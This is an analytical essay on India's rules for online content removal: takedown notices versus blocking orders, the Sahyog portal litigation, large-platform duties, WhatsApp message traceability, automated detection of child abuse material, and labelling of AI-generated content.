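The government has two ways to get content removed. Nishith Desai Associates' *Revised framework for takedown notices to online intermediaries* (2025) compares them, and the main differences are these:

| | Takedown notice | Blocking order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) | Section 69A and the Blocking Rules of 2009 |
| Who issues it | Authorised central and state officers, including police | The central government, through MeitY |
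| Grounds | Any unlawful information | Sovereignty and integrity, defence, state security, foreign relations, public order, or incitement to a related serious offence |
| Safeguards | Since November 2025, written reasons and a monthly internal review | Written reasons, hearings and review after the decision |
| If the platform refuses | It risks its safe harbour | Up to seven years in prison and a fine |

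A takedown notice has less legal force than a Section 69A blocking order, because a company commits no offence by ignoring it. But officials can use it on more grounds and with less procedure. According to Nishith Desai Associates, this created a parallel mechanism that, before the 2025 amendment, could bypass the limits in Section 69A.

Blocking orders are typically confidential, according to South First's *Delhi HC orders immediate restoration of blocked parody X accounts*, so users may struggle to find out why they lost an account. In the parody accounts case, X Corp had told MeitY that blocking whole accounts was "disproportionate" and asked for a review. The government also used Section 69A on 21 May 2026 to block the X account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a political pressure group, four days after the group began. Its founder went to the Delhi High Court within a week, according to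 SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking*.

The distinction also helps to interpret official statements. In October 2026 a senior MeitY official said the ministry was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). Even if this is right, the statement does not cover notices from police forces and other ministries, and it may not cover MeitY's own blocking orders.

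### Can a notice rest on "any law"?

Rule 3(1)(d) lists constitutional grounds for removing content, but it also covers information prohibited under "any law", which makes the list almost redundant. This catch-all is hard to reconcile with *Shreya Singhal*, in which the Supreme Court held that unlawful acts beyond the grounds in Article 19(2) "obviously cannot form any part of Section 79".

The government could answer that an officer who relies on a valid law stays within Article 19(2), because a law restricting speech is valid only if it fits that article. This is true of statutes about speech, but many statutes regulate something else. The law against touting railway tickets, for example, validly regulates trade, and an officer could properly cite it against a tout's advertisement. But a notice citing it against a journalist's post explaining how touts operate would restrict speech for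 a reason the Constitution does not list, although the words of Rule 3(1)(d) might seem to permit it.

The Ministry of Railways has authority to send notices about information prohibited under any law that concerns it. *X Corp vs Union Of India* (Nagaprasanna, 2025) reproduces a list of such authorisations that X Corp put before the Karnataka High Court. The list names six central ministries, including Defence and Heavy Industries, and thirty police authorities. Many of the authorisations refer simply to "unlawful" content. Taken literally, then, the catch-all in Rule 3(1)(d) fails the test in *Shreya Singhal*, though a court could uphold it by reading the constitutional limit into it.

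### Who may sign a notice

Until late 2025 the Rules did not specify how senior an official had to be to send a takedown notice. MeitY replaced Rule 3(1)(d) on 22 October 2025, with effect from 15 November. Actual knowledge can now arise only from a court order or a "reasoned intimation, in writing", which must meet several conditions:

- **Rank.** The authorising officer must be at least a Joint Secretary, a senior civil service grade, or the equivalent. A Director may act where no Joint Secretary is in post. For the police the minimum is a Deputy Inspector General whom the government has specially authorised.
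- **Contents.** The notice must state the legal basis, the statutory provision, the nature of the unlawful act, and the exact web address or other location of the content.
- **Review.** Once a month, an officer of at least Secretary rank must check that the notices were necessary, proportionate and consistent with Section 79(3)(b).

The government said in the Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) that these changes uphold "the principles of natural justice". Natural justice normally includes a chance to be heard, which the amendment does not give the user. The reviewer works for the same government as the officer who sent the notice, and the review can come weeks after the content has been removed. Nishith Desai Associates found it unclear whether a review could lead to a notice being withdrawn.

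The requirements on the sender's rank and the notice's contents are still useful, since a platform can check them without judging the post. Khaitan & Co's *Amendment to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules* (2025) points out that the grounds for removal stayed just as broad. The new text also dropped the proviso that protected a platform's voluntary removals, apparently without explanation. The February 2026 amendment restored protection for removals that comply with the Rules, including automated removals.

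Some police officers appear not to follow the new requirements. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices through X about his videos, from the police in Saharanpur and Muzaffarnagar. One video showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said that inspectors, who rank well below a Deputy Inspector General, had sent both notices, and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them.

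This is Gupta's account, and an inspector may only have forwarded notices that someone more senior had approved. If nobody had, the notices did not create actual knowledge, and X could have kept the videos online without risking its safe harbour on that ground, though a platform would have had to find this out within three hours.

The requirement for specific reasons has also led to disputes. On 8 May 2026, Tamil Nadu's Cyber Crime Wing issued a notice demanding the removal of several posts on X, and one user challenged it in court. He described one of the posts as political criticism and argued that the police had grouped posts by different people under a single direction without examining each one.

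### Sahyog and the X Corp case

Officials send many of these notices through Sahyog, an online portal that the Ministry of Home Affairs launched in 2024. The ministry's cybercrime centre set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* traces the portal's origin to a 2024 Delhi High Court order in *Shabana v. Govt of NCT of Delhi*. Central ministries, state governments and local police use it. A single channel helps platforms see that a notice is authentic, and it also makes notices much easier to send.

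X Corp contested the use of Section 79(3)(b) and asked the Karnataka High Court to declare Rule 3(1)(d) and Sahyog invalid. It accepted that the government may tell a company that it considers a post unlawful, but argued that a company should lose the safe harbour only if it ignores a court order, an order under Section 69A, or an order under another statute that expressly authorises blocking. Otherwise, X Corp said, thousands of officers could censor posts by threatening companies with the loss of the safe harbour.

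Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition, reasoning that *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with the 2011 Rules and did not control the 2021 Rules. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the freedom of speech that Article 19 gives to citizens.

The first reason is hard to accept. The Supreme Court attached its limit to Section 79(3)(b) itself, which Parliament has not changed since, and new rules can't widen the section. The second reason may defeat X's case, but Indian users and publishers can still make the same argument. DigiPub, an association of Indian digital news publishers, has appealed against the ruling alongside X. Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought their own petitions in Bombay.

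The Supreme Court stayed those four cases on 22 July 2026, according to Bar and Bench. The central government had asked to move them to the Supreme Court for a ruling on whether Section 79(3)(b) is constitutional (Hindustan Times, *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal*, 2026). On 11 September the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned the two petitions before it (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). The stay stops only the litigation, so officials can keep sending notices through Sahyog.

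### Must anyone tell the user?

Users can hardly challenge a notice they have never seen. The Rules do not require anyone to inform them of a takedown order, but a High Court held in October 2026 that doing so is essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026) reports that the court, the Punjab and Haryana High Court, ruled that users must receive a copy of the government's notice to the platform.

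MeitY's advisory on sharing takedown notices with users followed about six weeks later. Hindustan Times noted that it does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A. It therefore does not help a user whose account is blocked under a confidential order. The advisory is also not yet binding.

A three-hour deadline leaves almost no time to hear from the user before content is removed. Telling the user afterwards is better than nothing, but the content will usually be gone by then. The government could keep the short limit for urgent material, such as intimate images or calls to violence, and let users reply before anything else is removed.

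### What Meta's figures can show

Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India between January and June 2026, compared with 28,000 in the same months of 2025. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* takes these numbers from the company's transparency report. The figure for July to December 2025 was 41,400, so nearly all of the increase came in 2026. Only Indonesia, with 20.6 million, had a higher total.

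The Press Information Bureau says most takedowns in the past two years targeted financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. The Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC.in) found that most of the content taken down after a protest by young people in May 2026 was political. Its *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) also documents restrictions on journalists, opposition politicians and activists around the October protests over the conduct of elections.

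These accounts may both be correct, because they describe different sets of removals. The government's claim covers all kinds of content over two years, while the Centre's covers only the aftermath of a protest. The Centre also presumably hears more from activists than from people whose fraudulent advertisements were removed. Even if most removals concern fraud, many could still be political. If only one percent of Meta's 5.44 million items were political, that would be 54,400, which is more than everything the company restricted in the previous six months.

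Outsiders cannot check either account without the notices. Surya and Usmani report that a freedom of information request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered, and that only one police station answered questions sent to the Delhi police.

The figures can't show that the three-hour limit caused the increase, because they count restricted items, while the amendment changed how quickly platforms must act. A shorter deadline could raise the count by leaving companies less time to refuse doubtful notices, but it does not by itself cause officials to send more notices. The new limits also took effect fifty days into the half-year. The May protest fell in the same period, and officials may have used Sahyog more or Meta may have automated more of its removals.

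To isolate the effect of the deadline, one would need to know how many notices Meta received each month, how many it refused, and how long it took to act before and after 20 February. If the share of refusals fell just after that date while the notices stayed similar, that would be fairly good evidence that the shorter limit made the company more compliant.

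## What more must platforms with over five million users do?

Rule 4 places additional duties on every "significant social media intermediary". This is a service that "primarily or solely" enables online interaction between users and lets them create, share or view information. It must also have more than fifty lakh (five million) registered users in India, a threshold the central government sets by notification.

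Estimates the government cited in February 2021 put WhatsApp at 530 million Indian users, 106 times the five-million threshold, and Twitter at 17.5 million, three and a half times the threshold. Five million is only about 0.35 percent of India's population, so networks much smaller than these also qualify. By comparison, the European Union's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population.

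The Indian test counts registered users, whether or not they are active. A network with six million mostly abandoned accounts is over the threshold, while a video site with many viewers may be under it if they never sign in. It can also be unclear whether a service "primarily" enables interaction between users, as the definition requires. A bank's app with a help forum clearly doesn't, but a multiplayer game that people use largely for its chat rooms might. The Rules have no procedure for designating a company, so each one has to work out its own status.

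A service that meets neither test can still come under Rule 4. Rule 6 lets MeitY extend any or all of the duties to a smaller intermediary if the service may create a "material risk of harm" to India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order. MeitY must do this through an order with written reasons. It must consider whether users can interact, even if that isn't the service's main purpose, and whether content can spread widely. The order can cover just one part of a service, such as the chat function in a game. This is a sensible way to deal with a small app that extremists favour, but the rule does not require MeitY to hear from the company before issuing the order.

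### Three officers who live in India

The government notified the threshold on 26 February 2021, and the companies had three months, until 26 May, to comply. By then each had to publish a physical contact address in India and appoint employees resident in the country to three posts:

- **Chief Compliance Officer.** This person must be one of the company's key managers or another senior employee, and is responsible for its compliance with the IT Act and the Rules.
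- **Nodal contact person.** This employee coordinates with law enforcement agencies at all hours, and cannot also be the Chief Compliance Officer.
- **Resident Grievance Officer.** This employee handles users' complaints within the deadlines that apply to every intermediary.

The Chief Compliance Officer can be personally liable in proceedings over a user's post if he or she fails to ensure that the company observes due diligence. A proviso in the text that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology notified guarantees the company a hearing before liability is imposed, but it does not mention the officer.

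The case for resident officers is fairly strong. Indian subsidiaries of foreign platforms had often told courts and police that they only sold advertising and that the American parent ran the service, which left victims and investigators with nobody to approach. A contact person and a grievance officer solve that problem. Personal liability instead gives the company a reason to obey doubtful orders, to protect a colleague. Section 85 of the IT Act already allowed prosecutors to pursue the people in charge of a company that commits an offence, but under Rule 4 the police know in advance whom to pursue.

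### Twitter's dispute with the government

Twitter missed the deadline. Two days before it, the Delhi police had visited the company's offices because it had labelled a tweet by a spokesman of the governing party "manipulated media". On 27 May Twitter asked for at least three more months and said it was worried about its staff. MeitY refused to treat this as an excuse and on 5 June sent what it called one last notice.

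In mid-June the police in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, opened a criminal case against Twitter and several journalists over posts about a video of an assault on an elderly Muslim man. They summoned Manish Maheshwari, the head of Twitter's Indian business, who replied that he had no control over content. The Karnataka High Court set aside the coercive form of the summons in July. The case helps explain why a company might hesitate to name an employee who is answerable for its users' posts.

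Twitter named an interim grievance officer, but he left within weeks. The company then listed an executive based in the United States, who did not meet the residence requirement. Meanwhile, a lawyer, Amit Acharya, had complained to the Delhi High Court that he could find no resident officer to hear his grievance about two tweets. In early July, the government replied that all three posts were vacant and that Twitter had therefore lost its safe harbour.

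The company then appointed a Chief Compliance Officer whom it described as a "contingent worker", hired through a contractor. Justice Rekha Palli rejected the appointment on 28 July because the rule requires a senior employee. Twitter made permanent appointments in early August, and on 10 August the government told the court that the company appeared to comply.

No court ruled on whether Twitter lacked immunity in the meantime or would have been liable for any particular post. But uncertainty about the safe harbour and a live police case put enough pressure on Twitter for the government to get what it wanted in eleven weeks.

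### What the monthly reports leave out

Every month, a large platform must publish the number of complaints it received, the action it took, and the number of items it removed after finding them with automated tools. WhatsApp, for example, reported that it banned about 9.9 million Indian accounts in January 2025, including 1.3 million before any user had reported them. It received roughly 9,500 complaints through its grievance channels that month and acted on about 240.

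These numbers are hard to interpret. WhatsApp counts both banning an account and restoring a banned one as "action", so the 240 cases combine opposite grievances. A low rate of action might mean that the Grievance Officer ignores people, or that most of them wrote about something else, such as a lost password. The total number of bans also doesn't show how many were mistakes. Estimating that would require the number of banned users who appealed and the share who won, or an independent check of a random sample of bans.

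The rule also does not expressly require figures on government takedown notices, the platform's refusals or its response times. Companies count different things: one may report accounts, another links and a third "pieces of content", so adding or ranking their totals is not meaningful. MeitY could fix much of this without changing the Rules, because it can specify further information for the reports.

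### Verification, and notice before removal

Large platforms must let users in India verify their accounts voluntarily, for example with an Indian mobile number, and must display a visible mark on verified accounts. They may not use the verification information for any other purpose without the user's consent. A mark may deter some impersonators, although control of a phone number is weak evidence of identity. Verification also makes anonymous critics easier to identify, because investigators can demand the number from the platform.

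Platforms must give each complainant a ticket number to track the complaint and, as far as is reasonable, reasons for the outcome. They must also mark advertising and sponsored content as such.

Rule 4(8) applies when a platform removes a user's post on its own initiative for breaching the Rule 3(1)(b) list. Before removing the post, the platform must tell the user what it is doing and why. It must then give the user an adequate chance to dispute the decision and ask for the post back, with the Resident Grievance Officer overseeing the process. This addresses the government's complaint in 2021 that platforms gave users no hearing.

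The requirement to give notice beforehand has no exception for urgent cases. Read literally, it obliges a platform to notify a person distributing child abuse material before deleting it, though the platform could presumably send the notice immediately before the deletion. Rule 4(8) also leaves out removals that follow a government notice, so a user has a clearer right to an explanation when a platform removes a post on its own initiative than when it acts on a notice from a police officer.

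### Tracing the first sender of a message

Rule 4(2) requires large services that are "primarily in the nature of messaging" to be able to identify the first originator of a message, meaning the person who first sent it on that service. The government began pressing WhatsApp for this in 2018, after rumours about child kidnappers, many of them spread on the app, led mobs to kill more than two dozen people. WhatsApp limited forwarding in response but refused to trace messages.

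A court or the competent authority under Section 69 of the IT Act can order tracing. The competent authority is normally the top civil servant in the central or a state home department, and does not need a judge's approval. The order must concern an offence related to India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order, incitement to such an offence, or rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material. The list is followed by the phrase "punishable with imprisonment for a term of not less than five years", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether this minimum applies to every offence listed or only to the sexual ones.

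An official may not order tracing where a less intrusive method would work. The service does not have to disclose the contents of any message, or anything about other users. If the first sender is abroad, the rule treats the first person to send the message within India as its originator. A woman in Kochi who forwards a rumour written by someone else and sent to her by her cousin in Dubai could become its "first originator".

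WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. The company's servers carry a scrambled version, and the same sentence looks different each time someone sends it, so the servers cannot recognise a forwarded rumour. Officials suggested giving each message a "hash", a short string of characters that a program calculates from the text and that works as a fingerprint. Tracing would then go roughly as follows:

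1. The sender's phone calculates the hash and sends it to the server along with the encrypted message.
2. The server records the hash, the account and the time.
3. Investigators who already have a copy of the message bring it to the company.
4. The company calculates the hash of that copy and looks up the earliest account to have sent it.

The company can't know in advance which message it will be asked about, so it would have to keep such a record for every message from every user. Rule 4(2) does not specify for how long. The record would also weaken the secrecy of the messages, even though it would not contain their text. Anyone with access to it could take a sentence such as "I will speak to the reporter tomorrow", calculate its hash and find out who sent it.

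The system would also be easy to evade. If a forwarder changed one character, the hash would change and that person would appear to be the originator. So would someone who copied a rumour from a website.

In 2019 the cryptographers Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart described a better scheme. Each forwarded message carries an encrypted pointer to the previous one, which the platform can follow only after a recipient reports the message and supplies a key. The platform learns nothing about the content of unreported messages, which weakens the claim that any form of tracing must expose what people write. But the platform must still store data about every message, and tracing still stops at anyone who pastes the text instead of forwarding it.

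### WhatsApp's challenge

WhatsApp asked the Delhi High Court to strike down Rule 4(2) on 25 May 2021, the day before the deadline. It argued that the rule exceeds the IT Act and violates the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* in 2017. Under *Puttaswamy*, an intrusion on privacy must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim.

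The government replied that no fundamental right is absolute, that it would use tracing only as a last resort for serious crimes, and that ordinary users would notice no change. It said the company must find a technical solution if tracing and encryption conflict. It also argued that WhatsApp, as a foreign company, cannot claim constitutional rights, and that a business that makes money from its users' data is in no position to defend their privacy.

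The last argument is irrelevant to whether the rule is lawful, because users have a right to privacy whatever WhatsApp's motives are. The point about last resort is stronger, but it only concerns when officials may ask for a name. The service must already have collected records about hundreds of millions of people whom nobody suspects. Whether the rule is proportionate depends mostly on that collection, and on how often the earliest sender in the records would be the author.

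A case from Tripura, in the north-east, shows how broadly officials might interpret the grounds. In 2023 a trial court there ordered WhatsApp to identify the first originator of a fake resignation letter from the state's chief minister. The Tripura High Court stayed the order, partly because the lower court had not addressed how much the letter threatened public order.

In April 2024 WhatsApp's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that if the company had to break encryption, "WhatsApp goes". The judges said that privacy was not absolute and that somebody would have to strike a balance. The High Court now has the case alongside the petitions the Supreme Court transferred to Delhi, and it appears not to have decided the case by early December 2026.

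### Automated detection

Rule 4(4), as notified in 2021, requires large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find any depiction of rape or child sexual abuse, real or simulated, and anything "exactly identical" to content the platform has already removed under a court order or government notice. The platform must show a warning to anyone who tries to open the material. According to the legal directory Chambers, Rules 4(2) and 4(4) have also covered synthetic content since February 2026.

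To find new abuse imagery, a program has to classify what a picture shows, and it may mislabel a medical photograph or a family's beach picture as abuse. A program can easily detect exact copies by comparing hashes, but this method doesn't account for context. If the police have a video removed and a newspaper uploads the same clip to report on the removal, the program will flag the newspaper's copy too, even though no official has considered it.

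As safeguards, the rule requires that the measures be proportionate to users' interests in free speech and privacy, that people oversee the tools, and that the platform periodically review them for accuracy, fairness, bias and their effect on privacy and security. The platform does this review itself and need not publish it, so outsiders can't tell how well the review works. On an encrypted messaging service, the tools would have to run on users' phones to read private messages, and a company could reasonably argue that this is disproportionate.

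### The Supreme Court's order on child abuse material

The Supreme Court has gone further than Rule 4(4) on child sexual abuse material. In September 2024, in *Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish*, it held that a platform keeps its safe harbour only if it removes such material and immediately reports it to the police under the law on child sexual offences. The Alliance later returned to the Court, arguing that platforms were not uniformly complying, according to Yadav's *Supreme Court gives Centre last chance to explain steps taken*.

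The Court responded with a 136-page order on 15 October 2026. It told the central government to draw up guidelines for national databases of hashes and web addresses, with safeguards against wrongful deletion, according to Outlook India's *SC Rejects Blanket Internet Curbs On Children, Orders Stronger Online Safety Framework* (2026). LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Directs Union To Create National Database On Child Sexual Exploitation* (2026) reports that the Court also gave platforms directions on detection and removal.

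Under Rule 4(4), apart from trying to recognise abuse imagery, a platform need only look for copies of what it has itself removed. With a shared database, every participating platform can find a file that one of them has identified, so a victim need not report it to each. A mistaken entry would affect just as many platforms, so the safeguards matter. Platforms can't use the database to detect new images, including newly generated ones, until somebody has identified them and added their hashes.

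The Court considered using Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown notices, but said its expectations of the portal were "much more than what it is, as of now, capable of doing", according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). Police forces already use Sahyog to send notices about political posts, so using it to remove content automatically across platforms would also require firm limits on what officials can add to the system.

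Yadav reports in *Children too have fundamental right to access internet* that the judges also counted intermediaries that fail to detect and remove the material among the wrongdoers. This standard is stricter than "endeavour" and is in tension with the "actual knowledge" test in *Shreya Singhal*. The Court can fairly distinguish the two situations, because sexual images of children are illegal in any context and a platform rarely has to weigh competing claims about them, as it would with defamation.

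In *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), the Supreme Court of India also discusses "exemplary" fines for platforms that persistently fail to comply, and a need to "move beyond" Section 79. Fines would suit the problem better than the loss of safe harbour, because a regulator could match them to the failure. The Court has tentatively listed the case for 10 December 2026, according to IANS's *Take child sexual abuse material circulation on social media seriously* (2026).

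### Declarations that content is AI-generated

The February 2026 amendment also requires large platforms to ask users whether what they upload is synthetically generated, use technical measures to check the answer, and clearly label the content if it is synthetic. This applies whichever tool the user made it with, so a platform can't leave the labelling to the tool's developer.

Even honest users may find the question difficult because the legal definition requires so much judgement, and dishonest users will answer no. The duty's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how well the platform can check the answers. This is easy when a file's embedded metadata is intact. Otherwise the platform must rely on software that estimates whether the file is synthetic.

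Even a good detector makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose users upload a million videos, 50,000 of them synthetic, and the detector catches 90 percent of the synthetic ones while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the genuine ones. It catches 45,000 synthetic videos and misses 5,000. It also flags 19,000 genuine videos, so about three in ten flagged videos are genuine.

A platform could use the detector only to select videos for human review, but reviewers may not be able to tell which are fake either. If the platform labels everything the detector flags, some authentic footage of, say, a police beating will carry an official-looking label marking it as computer-generated. The officers could then cite the label in their defence. If the platform raises the detector's threshold to avoid this, more fakes will go unlabelled, and viewers who have grown used to labels may take them for real.
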